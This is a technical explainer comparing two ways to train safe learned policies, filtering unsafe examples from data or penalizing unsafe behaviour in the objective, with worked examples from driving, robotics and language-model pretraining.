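# Filtering Training Data or Penalizing Unsafe Behaviour: Two Routes to Safe Learned Policies

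## Background: learned policies, unsafe examples and safety costs

Filtering and penalizing are two ways to train a machine-learning system on recorded behaviour without teaching it the unsafe parts. The system may be a robot or car controller trained on a log of earlier driving, or a language model trained on a large collection of web pages. Some of the recorded behaviour is dangerous or abusive, and a system trained only to reproduce its data will reproduce that behaviour too. Filtering removes the unsafe examples before training, while penalizing keeps them and changes the training objective to discourage the behaviour they show.

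### Policies, trajectories and imitation

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action $a$ in each situation $s$. In current systems the rule is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its internal numbers, called weights. A *trajectory* is the record of one complete episode, including the opening situation, each action and its result, and any scores for the steps.

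When a driver changes lanes on a motorway, the situation at each instant is the position and speed of the nearby cars, and the action is a small adjustment of steering and speed. The driver may reach the faster lane without crashing but end up only a few metres in front of another car. Logs of ordinary traffic can easily contain such moments. *HAD-Gen* (2025), for instance, uses 30 hours of motorway traffic filmed by drones. It computes each car's time headway, the gap in seconds, to the car ahead and the car behind, which is one way to measure whether cars are too close.

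The textual counterpart is a forum post abusing another user, collected by a web crawler along with everything else. Such pages are a small share of the web, but there are many of them. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, labelled three million pages from three widely used web collections and found that between 2.1% and 4.1% were toxic, a category that includes promoting violence and giving instructions for self-harm.

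The simplest way to learn from either record is *behaviour cloning*, which trains the policy to predict the recorded action in each recorded situation:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{(s,a)\,\in\,\text{data}} \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

This formula treats the tight lane change and a good one the same way, as sequences of actions to predict. A policy that fits the data well will therefore cut in about as often as the recorded drivers did.

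### Reward, cost and the constrained problem

Researchers compare trajectories by attaching numbers to their steps. *Reward* measures success at the task, such as progress along the route. *Cost* measures unsafe behaviour and is recorded separately in the data. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) includes driving tasks in which cost comes from collisions, leaving the road and speeding. Under that definition, the tight lane change has zero cost if the driver kept to the speed limit. Anyone who thinks it unsafe has to write a cost function that depends on the gap. Both filtering and penalizing therefore depend on someone's decision about what counts as harm.

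Why not simply subtract the harm from the reward? Some researchers do. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) uses a single reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. A crash then cancels exactly one arrival, a rate of exchange that the designers fixed in advance. Keeping cost separate lets them set a limit instead. Write $R(\tau)$ for the total reward of a trajectory $\tau$, $C(\tau)$ for its total cost, and $\kappa$ for the *cost threshold*, the largest total allowed. The constrained decision problem is then

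$$\max_{\pi}\; \bar{R}(\pi) \quad \text{while keeping} \quad \bar{C}(\pi) \le \kappa,$$

where $\bar{R}(\pi)$ and $\bar{C}(\pi)$ are the expected values of $R(\tau)$ and $C(\tau)$, that is, their averages over the trajectories that the policy produces when it acts. This is the problem as Liu and colleagues define it, and *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the same form. In the driving tasks Liu and colleagues set $\kappa$ at 10, 20 and 40, for episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The usual way to solve the problem is to put a weight on cost, the Lagrange multiplier, and subtract the weighted excess over the threshold from the reward, as in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

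The constraint limits only the average cost, so individual episodes can exceed the threshold. With $\kappa = 10$, a policy that drives nine episodes at zero cost and incurs a cost of 80 in the tenth averages 8, which satisfies the constraint. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point and proposes also checking each action as it is executed. Since costs are never negative, only a threshold of zero rules out costly episodes entirely.

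### Learning from a fixed dataset

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximize reward, normally through repeated trials in which the policy acts and the training algorithm records what happened and updates the policy. Trials with a half-trained policy are unacceptable on a public road or in a hospital. *Offline* learning avoids them. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines it as finding the best possible policy from a static dataset, with no further interaction with the environment during training.

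Offline learning is difficult because the data may not show what would have happened if the driver had acted differently. Suppose that in every recording of a certain traffic pattern, the driver changes lanes by cutting in and never waits behind the other car. A trial would quickly show whether waiting is better, but an offline method has to extrapolate from other situations. Levine and colleagues describe offline learning as answering "what if" questions, for which standard machine learning is poorly suited because it assumes that use will resemble training. They call the mismatch between training and use *distributional shift*. Optimization makes the problem worse, because a search for the action with the highest estimated value tends to find actions whose value is overestimated. Liu and colleagues observe that underestimating safety costs leads to reckless policies, while overestimating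 them leads to timid ones.

Behaviour cloning avoids most of this because it estimates no values and stays close to the data. However, according to *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it often cannot outperform the behaviour it copies. It also has its own form of distributional shift. A small mistake puts the car somewhere the recorded drivers never were, where the policy has had no training, so further mistakes become likely. Levine and colleagues quantify this using $\epsilon$, the error rate on situations like those in the data, and $H$, the number of steps in an episode. Even if every recorded action is the best possible one, the tightest guarantee on the number of mistakes per episode grows as $H^2\epsilon$. If an expert could also label the situations that the policy itself gets into, the guarantee would improve to $H\epsilon$. For an episode of 100 steps and an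 error rate of one in a thousand, these expressions give 10 mistakes and 0.1 mistakes respectively. Both are worst-case bounds, and real policies can do much better.

Policies that imitate experts can also do badly. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a policy at the self-driving company Waymo to imitate 30 million examples of expert driving, about 60 days' worth. The policy would get stuck behind a car parked on a narrow street, or hit it, when there was room to edge past. The data contained no real collisions, so the policy had no examples of what the experts were avoiding.

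Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* that expert drivers rarely come close to breaking a rule, and that a model that scores trajectories needs examples from both sides of a rule's limit to learn where that limit is. This matters when comparing filtering with penalizing, because an unsafe recording is a bad example to imitate but also provides evidence of where the limit lies.

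### Language models as policies

A language model writes text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The text so far is the situation and the next token is the action, so the model is a policy in exactly the sense above. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, use the same letter for it. The log-probability of a document $x$ is a sum over its tokens,

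$$\log \pi(x) = \sum_{j} \log \pi(x_j \mid x_1, \dots, x_{j-1}),$$

and ordinary training maximizes this sum over all documents. That is behaviour cloning, with the authors of the web as the demonstrators. The abusive post goes in on the same terms as an encyclopedia article. One thing is easier than in driving: the effect of an action on the text is certain, since the new token just joins the end. What the data leave out is the effect on the reader.

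The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers train these models. Developers first collect and clean the data, and may remove harmful material, including text that contains dangerous knowledge. In *pretraining*, the model then learns to predict text for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, which gives it broad knowledge. *Post-training* then shapes how the model responds. Developers may continue training it on examples chosen for a purpose, which is behaviour cloning again on a smaller and better dataset. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which they score the model's own outputs, rewarding the desirable ones and penalizing the rest. Reinforcement learning is not offline in the way that pretraining is, because the model produces new behaviour to be judged. Developers can filter or penalize in either pretraining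 or post-training, but a result from one stage may not hold in the other.

### Who supplies the safety labels

Both methods need a person or a program to label the unsafe examples. A simulator does this with the least effort. In the standard setup, described in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), the environment returns a cost alongside the reward at every step. A simulator can also label behaviour that nobody recorded. Li and colleagues shifted human trajectories step by step towards the road's edge or the car in front, and used the simulator to mark which versions broke a rule.

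Outside a simulator, people have to judge the examples. In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026), three participants compared 2,000 pairs of driving clips and said which clip they preferred or that they could not tell. The comparisons took about ten hours, or 18 seconds a pair. At that speed, judging the three million web pages of Mendu and colleagues would take about 15,000 hours, and those pages are a tiny fraction of a pretraining corpus.

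Web text therefore gets its labels from software. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) lists the usual kinds: blocklists of web addresses, lists of forbidden words, and classifiers, which are models trained to score a text. These labels can still depend indirectly on human judgement. Korbak and colleagues scored sentences with a toxicity classifier called Detoxify, and *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that Detoxify was trained on nearly two million comments labelled by people. Mendu and colleagues had two experts label 491 pages and used them to check instructions for the language model GPT-4 Omni, which then labelled the three million. On the experts' pages, the model flagged 79% of the toxic ones, and 87% of the pages it flagged were toxic. It had particular trouble with news reports that quote hateful statements without endorsing them. Such neutral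 discussion of harmful subjects made up between 3.4% and 10.6% of the web pages, more than the toxic material.

### The two routes

*Filtering* deletes the examples labelled unsafe before training, and behaviour cloning then learns from the rest. Liu and colleagues call the method BC-Safe when it trains only on trajectories whose total cost is within the threshold, and BC-All when it trains on everything. For text, one can drop every document whose average score falls below a cutoff. Cruder filters select examples by their source. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* clones only the expert driver of the recording vehicle and leaves out the surrounding traffic, partly because there was no guarantee that those people drove well. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that imitating only the good behaviour in a mixed dataset can already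 yield a better policy than the one that produced the data.

*Penalizing* keeps the unsafe examples in the data and lowers the objective when the policy behaves like them. For the abusive post, the penalty can be a term that lowers the probability of each of its tokens. For the lane change, it can be a cost on small gaps, and training must keep that cost below the threshold. If the data contain no unsafe examples, a developer can make some. Bansal and colleagues distorted their expert trajectories, let some of them run into other cars or off the road, and added a loss that grows with the overlap between the car's predicted position and any other object. They gave the distorted examples a tenth of the normal weight because they feared the policy would otherwise learn the distorted driving itself.

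### Three things "safe" can mean

People who call a trained system safe may mean quite different things. The most common meaning is that the system does no harm. For example, a self-driving car keeps a proper distance from other cars, and a chatbot does not abuse its users. Safety in this sense is a *propensity*, meaning what a system tends to do when it is able, and one measures it by observing the system's behaviour, including under provocation.

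A stricter aim is to make the system unable to do the harm. This hardly makes sense for driving, because the steering ability a policy needs to enter a gap also lets it hit a car. It makes good sense for language models, since some harms depend on knowledge that a model may lack, such as how to make a weapon. The distinction matters most when someone is trying to bypass the model's training or change it.

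Some models also need to recognise unsafe examples. A model that moderates a forum has to identify abuse that it should never write, and the driving model of Li and colleagues is built to rank proposed trajectories, including bad ones. Recognition is tested separately from behaviour. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) asks a model yes-or-no questions about whether a given text is toxic and compares the answers with human ratings. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) argue that filtering makes recognition and safe behaviour conflict, because a model trained without abusive posts is less likely to write one but also worse at spotting one.

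## Filtering: imitating only the safe examples

To filter a dataset, a developer first chooses the unit to keep or drop. In a driving log the unit is usually a whole trajectory. In text it can be a document, a passage or a single token. Each unit $u$ gets a score $C(u)$, such as its total cost or a toxicity rating, and only units that score at most $\kappa$ go into training. The objective is that of behaviour cloning, applied to what is left:

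$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{u \,:\, C(u) \le \kappa} \log \pi(u).$$

For a trajectory, $\log \pi(u)$ is the sum of $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ over its steps. A unit above the threshold has no influence on the policy, either as behaviour to imitate or as behaviour to avoid.

### What the filtered policy learns to copy

Let $p(u)$ be the distribution that produced the data. With plenty of data and a flexible enough policy, the objective above is highest when the policy reproduces

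$$p(u \mid \text{labelled safe}) = \begin{cases} p(u)\,/\,P(C \le \kappa) & \text{if } C(u) \le \kappa, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The filtered data follows the original distribution conditioned on the label "safe". If 80% of the data passes the filter, each remaining example becomes 1.25 times as likely. Their relative probabilities don't change, so a drive that only just passed gets the same weight in training as an equally common careful one.

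A driving policy controls its own actions and nothing else on the road, so it helps to write the target for a single action. By Bayes' rule,

$$\pi_{\text{safe}}(a \mid s) = p(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{safe} \mid s)},$$

where $P(\text{safe} \mid s, a)$ is the share of recordings that finish within the threshold among those in which the driver took action $a$ in situation $s$. Suppose that 100 recordings contain the tight lane change from the previous section, and that the driver cuts in in 60 of them and waits in the other 40. Twenty of the cut-ins end above the threshold and none of the waits do. Filtering leaves 80 recordings, 40 of them with a cut-in, and the cloned policy cuts in half the time instead of 60% of the time. The risky action is still common because most of the drivers who took it got away with it.

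Filtering out whole trajectories also discards good data. Fifty bad steps can disqualify an episode of 1,000, and the other 950 steps are then lost too. Language-model developers can filter much more finely, down to single tokens. A softer variant keeps every example but gives the poor ones a small weight. In $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) point out that such weighting discards or nearly discards much of the data, and they class it as a form of filtered imitation.

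### BC-Safe, step by step

*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) used BC-Safe as a baseline on simulated robots. In one task, a four-legged robot earns reward for running fast between two lines. Each step on which it crosses a line or breaks a speed limit has a cost of 1. Episodes last 200 steps and $\kappa$ is 10, so BC-Safe clones only the episodes with a total cost of 10 or less.

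"Safe" here means that the robot broke a rule on at most 5% of its steps. An episode with nine violations stays in the dataset, and the policy learns to imitate those violations too. Selection doesn't depend on reward, so BC-Safe imitates slow, safe runs as much as fast ones. This is one reason to expect it to be cautious, as it generally is in benchmarks.

The developer uses the threshold $\kappa$ only to select the data, and the trained network has no setting for changing it. The developer therefore has to train again after dropping the episodes with costs from 6 to 10 to tighten $\kappa$ from 10 to 5, or after adding back excluded episodes to loosen it to 20. Liu and colleagues' benchmark tests every method at three thresholds with three random seeds each, so BC-Safe needs three filtered datasets and nine trained policies per task. A stricter threshold also leaves less data, and none remains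 if the threshold is below the lowest cost of any recorded episode. A policy that takes the permitted cost as an input can avoid the retraining, but it also has to learn from high-cost episodes, so it no longer counts as filtering.

A threshold on the data also doesn't guarantee the same threshold on behaviour. In the transformer paper, Liu and colleagues also cloned episodes whose costs were close to the limit. The resulting policy incurred 3.6 times the permitted cost on one drone task and only about a quarter of it on another. The filter controls which episodes the policy imitates, but the cost depends on how closely the policy reproduces that behaviour when it acts.

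Filtering can also help methods that do more than imitate. In a separate experiment, the same researchers deleted only the episodes that were both over the threshold and more rewarding than those at the threshold. They then trained three standard offline reinforcement learning methods, all of which ignore cost. Averaged over two tasks, the cost fell from 3.6 to 0.97 times the limit for the first method, from 4.2 to 0.85 times for the second, and from 1.1 to 0.28 times for the third. The reward was unchanged for the first method and fell by about 21% for the second and 12% for the third. After the deletion, the most rewarding behaviour left in the data was also within the limit, so methods that sought only reward learned roughly safe behaviour.

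### Why developers like it

Not much can go wrong when training on filtered data, because it is still ordinary supervised learning with a fixed target. Developers can run the same code on the smaller dataset.

BC-Safe doesn't need a *cost critic*, a learned estimate of the future cost of taking an action in a given situation, because it uses the costs recorded in the data. Liu and colleagues explain why errors in this estimate do more damage than errors in estimated reward. To maximize reward, a method only has to rank the options, so adding the same error to all of them changes nothing. But cost has to be compared with a fixed limit. Suppose the limit is 10 and a policy's true cost is 12. If the critic's estimate is 9, training treats the policy as safe and applies no penalty.

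Filtering also has no cost weight to tune. The Lagrangian baselines in that study needed three constants to control how this weight changes during training, and a separate learning rate for the critic.

Supervised training also suits large models because it does not require the probability of an action. Many recent robot policies generate an action by gradually transforming random noise. Amin and colleagues note that such models do not readily give this probability, which makes the usual reinforcement learning updates hard to apply to them.

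### Small errors and missing recoveries

When the policy acts, its small mistakes lead to further ones, which is the *compounding error* described in the previous section. A driver who drifts slightly will steer back, but the policy can learn to do this only from recordings of drivers who had drifted.

Filtering can remove the recordings that show how to recover from unsafe states. Suppose a driver drifts onto the hard shoulder for 12 steps, at a cost of 1 per step, and then returns smoothly to the lane. The total cost of 12 exceeds the threshold $\kappa = 10$, so filtering discards the whole trajectory, including the return. The remaining trajectories come disproportionately from drivers who never needed to recover.

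The $H^2\epsilon$ bound from the previous section is due to Ross and Bagnell. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it as

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^{*}) + H^2 \epsilon,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost of $H$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1, $\pi^{*}$ is the expert, and $\epsilon$ is the error rate as before. The square comes from a simple worst case. If the policy has a chance $\epsilon$ of making its first mistake at each step, and every step from then on costs 1, the expected extra cost is at most $\epsilon\,(H + (H-1) + \dots + 1)$, or roughly half of $H^2\epsilon$. The full bound also covers policies whose mistakes come mostly at the start, when they do the most harm.

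Does this actually happen, or is the bound just pessimistic? Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. One slip makes every later item wrong until a second slip happens to undo it. The expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac{H}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{H+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

With an error rate of one in a thousand, this comes to 4.7 mistakes over 100 steps, compared with 0.1 if the errors did not compound. Doubling the length to 200 steps raises the number to 17.7, nearly four times as many.

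Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger ("dataset aggregation") as a remedy. The current policy acts, the expert labels each situation it reached with the right action, and training repeats on all the data collected so far. This reduces the extra cost to about $uH\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On a wide, empty road $u$ is small, but beside a cliff it can be as large as the length of the remaining episode, and the improvement disappears. DAgger also needs an expert who can respond to the mistakes of a half-trained policy, which a fixed log does not provide.

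*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the quadratic growth is not inevitable. It analysed how many demonstrations cloning needs with the logarithmic loss, the one used throughout this report. If the expert is deterministic, the policy class contains the expert, and the same network acts at every step, the guarantee on extra cost grows only linearly with episode length. An interactive expert cannot improve on that without further assumptions on the policy class. Quadratic growth can remain for experts who act partly at random. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the cloned policies did no worse on longer episodes after rewards were put on a common scale.

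Robots and cars may be a harder case, because steering angles and motor forces are continuous and a policy never matches them exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the error of a smooth, deterministic policy can grow exponentially with episode length, even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves. The result applies to any method that learns only from expert demonstrations, including offline reinforcement learning. On a system built to be difficult, the learned policies did worse than sending no commands at all.

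In the experiments, the problem was less severe for policies that commit to several actions at a time or generate actions from noise. Plain cloning also works if the expert data are sufficiently spread out around the usual path. Similarly, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that fitting expert data can guarantee agreement with the expert only near the expert's own trajectories. A strict safety filter tends to narrow that region, so it may remove some of the variety that cloning depends on.

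### Two studies at Waymo

*ChauffeurNet* (2018), an early test of what imitation lacks, used recordings without collisions, much like a log that has already been filtered. Bansal and colleagues distorted these recordings by moving the car up to half a metre along each axis in the middle of a trajectory, turning it by up to 60 degrees, and fitting a smooth path back to the original route. They also added losses that penalized collisions and leaving the road.

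They compared five versions in simulation. The first was plain cloning, the second added the distorted trajectories, and the third also added the new losses. The last two reduced the influence of imitation, one by halving its weight and the other by switching it off for a random half of the examples. All five handled stop signs, red lights and ordinary lane following, so they differed only in harder situations, each tested in 20 variations.

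In one test, the car approached a curve out of position. The version trained by plain cloning never recovered, the versions with distorted trajectories recovered in half the runs, and the two with reduced imitation recovered in every run. In another test, the car had to pass a parked vehicle. Four versions hit it about half the time, while the version that switched imitation off at random hit it in 10% of runs. In some of those runs, the car had too little time to swerve.

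Imitating examples of recovery fixed part of the problem. The collision loss helped with the parked car only once the researchers also weakened the imitation loss. It also needed the distorted examples, because a model that has learned to follow collision-free trajectories almost never predicts an overlap, so the collision loss soon has nothing to correct. When the car ahead was moving slowly, halving the weight on the imitation loss worked better than switching that loss off at random, which twice led the car to scrape the edge of the road. Each test had only 20 runs, so the smaller differences mean little.

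The researchers also measured how far each model's predicted path was from the expert's on 10,000 recorded examples. Plain cloning had the smaller error, even though it drove much worse. A model can do well on this kind of test without facing the results of its own mistakes.

Four years later, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined imitation with reinforcement learning on a much larger scale. Their data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second segments, with 6.4 million for training. The policy practised in a simulator and lost reward when it came within one metre of another object or the edge of the road. The reward covered nothing else. Imitation supplied the rest of the driving style, through the objective

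$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big],$$

where $R$ is the safety reward, $\gamma$ is a discount on later steps and $\lambda$ is the weight on imitation.

A separate model rated each segment's difficulty by how likely an existing planner was to crash or nearly crash in it. The table gives results for policies trained on the hardest tenth of the segments, the subset that gave every method its best results. A failure is any collision or departure from the road, and route progress is the distance covered relative to the human driver.

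| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, full test set | Route progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in the simulator | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

The headline 38% reduction in failures on the hardest segments is relative to the method in the second row, which imitates while practising in the simulator but has no collision penalty. Relative to plain cloning, the reduction is 55%. About half of that improvement came with practice alone, and the rest came when the safety reward was added.

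On the full test set, however, imitation with practice did slightly better than the combined method. The combined policy also covered about 10 percentage points less of the route than the cloned policy. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of that distance with little loss of safety. Part of the remaining gap may come from the simulator, in which other cars replayed their recorded movements and could not react. In 40 sampled failures for each method, a replayed car ran into the policy's car 15 times with the combined method and 6 times with imitation with practice.

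Both studies show that a policy cloned directly from a large collection of good driving still handles some rare situations poorly. Fixing this took examples or practice from outside the recordings. Neither study compared filtering dangerous driving out of a log with penalizing it in the same log.

### Learning from failures in 2025 and 2026

*FailPatch* (2026) describes learning from successes as the predominant approach for generalist robots. *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026) reports that failures and recoveries are also scarce in driving data. It adds that a path can be geometrically close to the expert's and still be unsafe in the same traffic, which is hard to learn from expert paths alone.

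Current driving models still have this old weakness. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) examined SimLingo, a model trained by imitation, and found that collisions accounted for about 80% of its failures in simulation. The model came much closer to collisions than the driving in its training data ever did. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compared a cloned model with one of the same design whose teacher had learned by driving among copies of itself. The cloned model crashed at an average speed of 5.27 metres per second, and the other at 1.95. The cloned model had too few examples of the moments before a stop to learn to brake for a slowing car.

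*Lao Siji* (2026) also supports ChauffeurNet's lesson about testing. It adapted the open-source driving software openpilot to simulated scenes reconstructed from real ones. Among a group of related training variants, longer imitation of recorded driving gave the smallest error against recorded paths but added the most at-fault failures when the model drove.

Researchers have changed how they use failures. *RoG-DAgger* runs an expert alongside the policy and trains on the expert's responses to dangerous situations, so the policy imitates the recovery rather than the mistake. *DriveZero* (2026) trains its teacher from scratch by reinforcement learning in simulated traffic, without human demonstrations. The teacher's experience then helps train a model that drives from cameras, for which learning by trial and error would require a lot of resources.

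In robotics, failure data increasingly comes from the policy's own attempts. *Failing Forward* (Zheng, Marri and colleagues, 2026) uses failed attempts by a robot model that acts on camera images and written instructions. The researchers trained one action generator on successes and another on failures, with both sharing the part that interprets images and language. When the robot acts, the failure generator predicts what a failing robot would do, and the system steers the robot's action away from that prediction. The steering depends on how far apart the two generators' predictions are. The researchers report that their system succeeds more often than existing models on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

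*WorldGuide* (2026) uses failures to train a *world model*, which predicts the results of actions. Some of these failures come from adding noise to a robot's commands or misplacing objects. Others come from half-trained versions of the policy, which tend to fail at decisive moments, for example by releasing an object too early. A world model trained without such examples may predict that a bad grasp will succeed. Including them allows the model to penalize actions that lead to failure, without the policy ever having to imitate those actions.

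The policy that Amin and colleagues built does train on failed attempts, but with each action labelled. A second network estimates how many steps remain until success, and each recorded action is marked positive or negative depending on whether it lowered that estimate by enough. Human corrections are always marked positive. The policy learns to predict actions given their marks, and in use it is always given the positive mark. On some of the hardest tasks, including folding varied laundry and making espresso, the full method more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. These gains come from the labels, new practice and human corrections together, so they do not isolate the value of keeping failures.

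This work strengthens the case against relying on safe examples alone, but it does not make filtering obsolete. Amin and colleagues still begin training on each new task by imitating demonstrations, with every mark set to positive. On one benchmark in *Scaling Self-Play*, the self-play model scored 50.1 points and its cloned counterpart scored 48.3, but a cloned model with extra simulated data reached 54.7. The curators of that extra data had searched for trajectories that scored highly on the benchmark's own measure, which is a kind of filtering. Selecting good examples can work very well when a simulator can supply new ones in the situations that matter.

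The robotics results are also limited evidence about safety. A failure in these experiments is often a dropped object or a badly folded shirt, so fewer failures mean a more reliable robot but not necessarily a less dangerous one. Most of the methods produce new failures by running the policy or disturbing a simulator, whereas a developer with only a fixed log must rely on the unsafe examples already in it.

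## Penalizing: training on everything with a cost for unsafe behaviour

To penalize unsafe behaviour, a developer trains the policy on the whole log with an objective that subtracts a penalty for expected cost. The difficulties are setting the size of that penalty and estimating the cost of a policy that has never acted.

### From a constraint to a penalty

The constrained problem asks for the highest expected reward $\bar{R}(\pi)$ among policies whose expected cost $\bar{C}(\pi)$ is at most $\kappa$. To turn this into a single objective, multiply the excess cost by a weight $\lambda \ge 0$, the *Lagrange multiplier*, and subtract the result from the reward:

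$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \bar{R}(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(\bar{C}(\pi) - \kappa\big).$$

If a policy exceeds the threshold, increasing $\lambda$ lowers $L$ without limit. If a policy stays within the threshold, subtracting the second term cannot lower $L$ below the reward, so the minimum over $\lambda$ is $\bar{R}(\pi)$, reached at $\lambda = 0$. The policy with the highest minimum is therefore the one with the highest reward among those within the threshold.

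In practice, algorithms reverse the order by looking for the best policy at a given $\lambda$ and then adjusting $\lambda$. Both orders give the same answer if at least one policy has a cost strictly below $\kappa$ and the search covers all possible policies, including random mixtures. Neural networks meet the second condition only approximately.

Reversing the order has a practical advantage. At a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda\kappa$ is a constant and doesn't affect which policy is best. What remains, as Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) point out in *COptiDICE*, is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which each step earns $r - \lambda c$, its reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost. Training then alternates between improving the policy on that combined reward and updating the multiplier:

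$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\bar{C}(\pi) - \kappa)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size.

Suppose, for example, that a driving policy can be more or less aggressive, and that the highest reward available at an expected cost of $C$ is $4C - C^2/10$. Without a penalty, the best policy has a cost of 20 and a reward of 40. With a multiplier of $\lambda$, the best policy has a cost of $20 - 5\lambda$. Let $\kappa = 10$ and $\eta = 0.1$, start from $\lambda = 0$, and assume that training finds the best policy each time.

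| Update | λ before | Cost of the best policy | Excess over κ | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 15 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 1.75 |

Each update halves the remaining distance to $\lambda = 2$, where the cost is exactly 10 and the reward is 30. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of violating the constraint. Here, raising $\kappa$ from 10 to 11 would raise the best reward by 1.9, or roughly $\lambda$.

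### Fixed and adaptive penalties

A developer can also fix $\lambda$ in advance, which amounts to setting $\eta = 0$. The driving reward in the opening section, +1 for arriving and −1 for crashing, includes a fixed penalty of this kind. In the example above, a weight of 1 gives a cost of 15, which breaks the limit, and a weight of 3 gives a cost of 5, which sacrifices more reward than necessary. Only a weight of 2 is right, and the developer cannot know that before training.

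Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against fixed penalty weights when a requirement must be met, partly because tuning them takes a lot of computation. In a replicated experiment on shrinking a neural network to half its size, finding a suitable weight took seven complete training runs, while a method that adapts the weight can do it in one. Suitable weights also vary a lot between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 on trained models in five simulated environments. The largest multiplier that kept more than 75% of the unpenalized reward was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in two.

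Sometimes no fixed weight works. Ramirez and colleagues give an example that can be restated as a policy with one setting, $x$, between 0 and $\pi/2$. Its reward is $-\cos x$ and its cost is $\sin x$, so both rise with $x$, and the limit on cost lies somewhere between 0 and 1. The best permitted setting has a cost exactly at the limit. But any fixed weight below 1 makes the largest $x$ optimal, at a cost of 1, and any weight above 1 makes $x = 0$ optimal, at a cost of 0. An adaptive multiplier finds the right setting if its updates are damped enough.

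They also object that fixed weights make it easy to relax a safety requirement without anyone noticing. Raising $\kappa$ openly changes the specification, whereas lowering a penalty weight looks like routine tuning. They accept that fixed weights suit softer preferences and that a constraint met on the training data may fail on new data.

Adaptive multipliers can oscillate. In the driving example, a step size of 0.3 moves the cost from 20 to 5, then to 12.5 and 8.75, overshooting each time before it settles. With a step size of 0.4, it never settles. The multiplier alternates between 0 and 4, and the policy's cost alternates between 20 and 0.

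Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain this with control theory. The multiplier is a running sum of past excesses, so it keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is falling quickly, and the penalty is at its peak by the time the policy is safe. They added two terms, one that responds to the current excess and one that responds to how fast the cost is changing, as in an industrial temperature controller. This damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations in simulated robot tasks. Liu and colleagues use the same kind of multiplier in their offline benchmark, but according to *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), this kind of multiplier still needs retuning for each environment.

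Oscillation is less dangerous offline because the policies don't act in the environment during training. But the developer still has to deploy one of them, and training may stop while the policy is unsafe.

### Estimating cost without acting

All of this assumes that the algorithm knows $\bar{C}(\pi)$. With a simulator it can run the policy and count. With only a fixed log it has to rely on a cost critic, written $Q_c(s,a)$, which assumes that the policy chooses every action after $a$. Training pushes the critic towards agreement with itself from one recorded step to the next:

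$$Q_c(s,a) \approx c + \gamma\, Q_c(s', a'),$$

where $c$ is the recorded cost of the step, $s'$ is the situation that followed, $a'$ is the action that the *current policy* would take there, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later steps. A second network, the reward critic $Q_r$, learns future reward in the same way.

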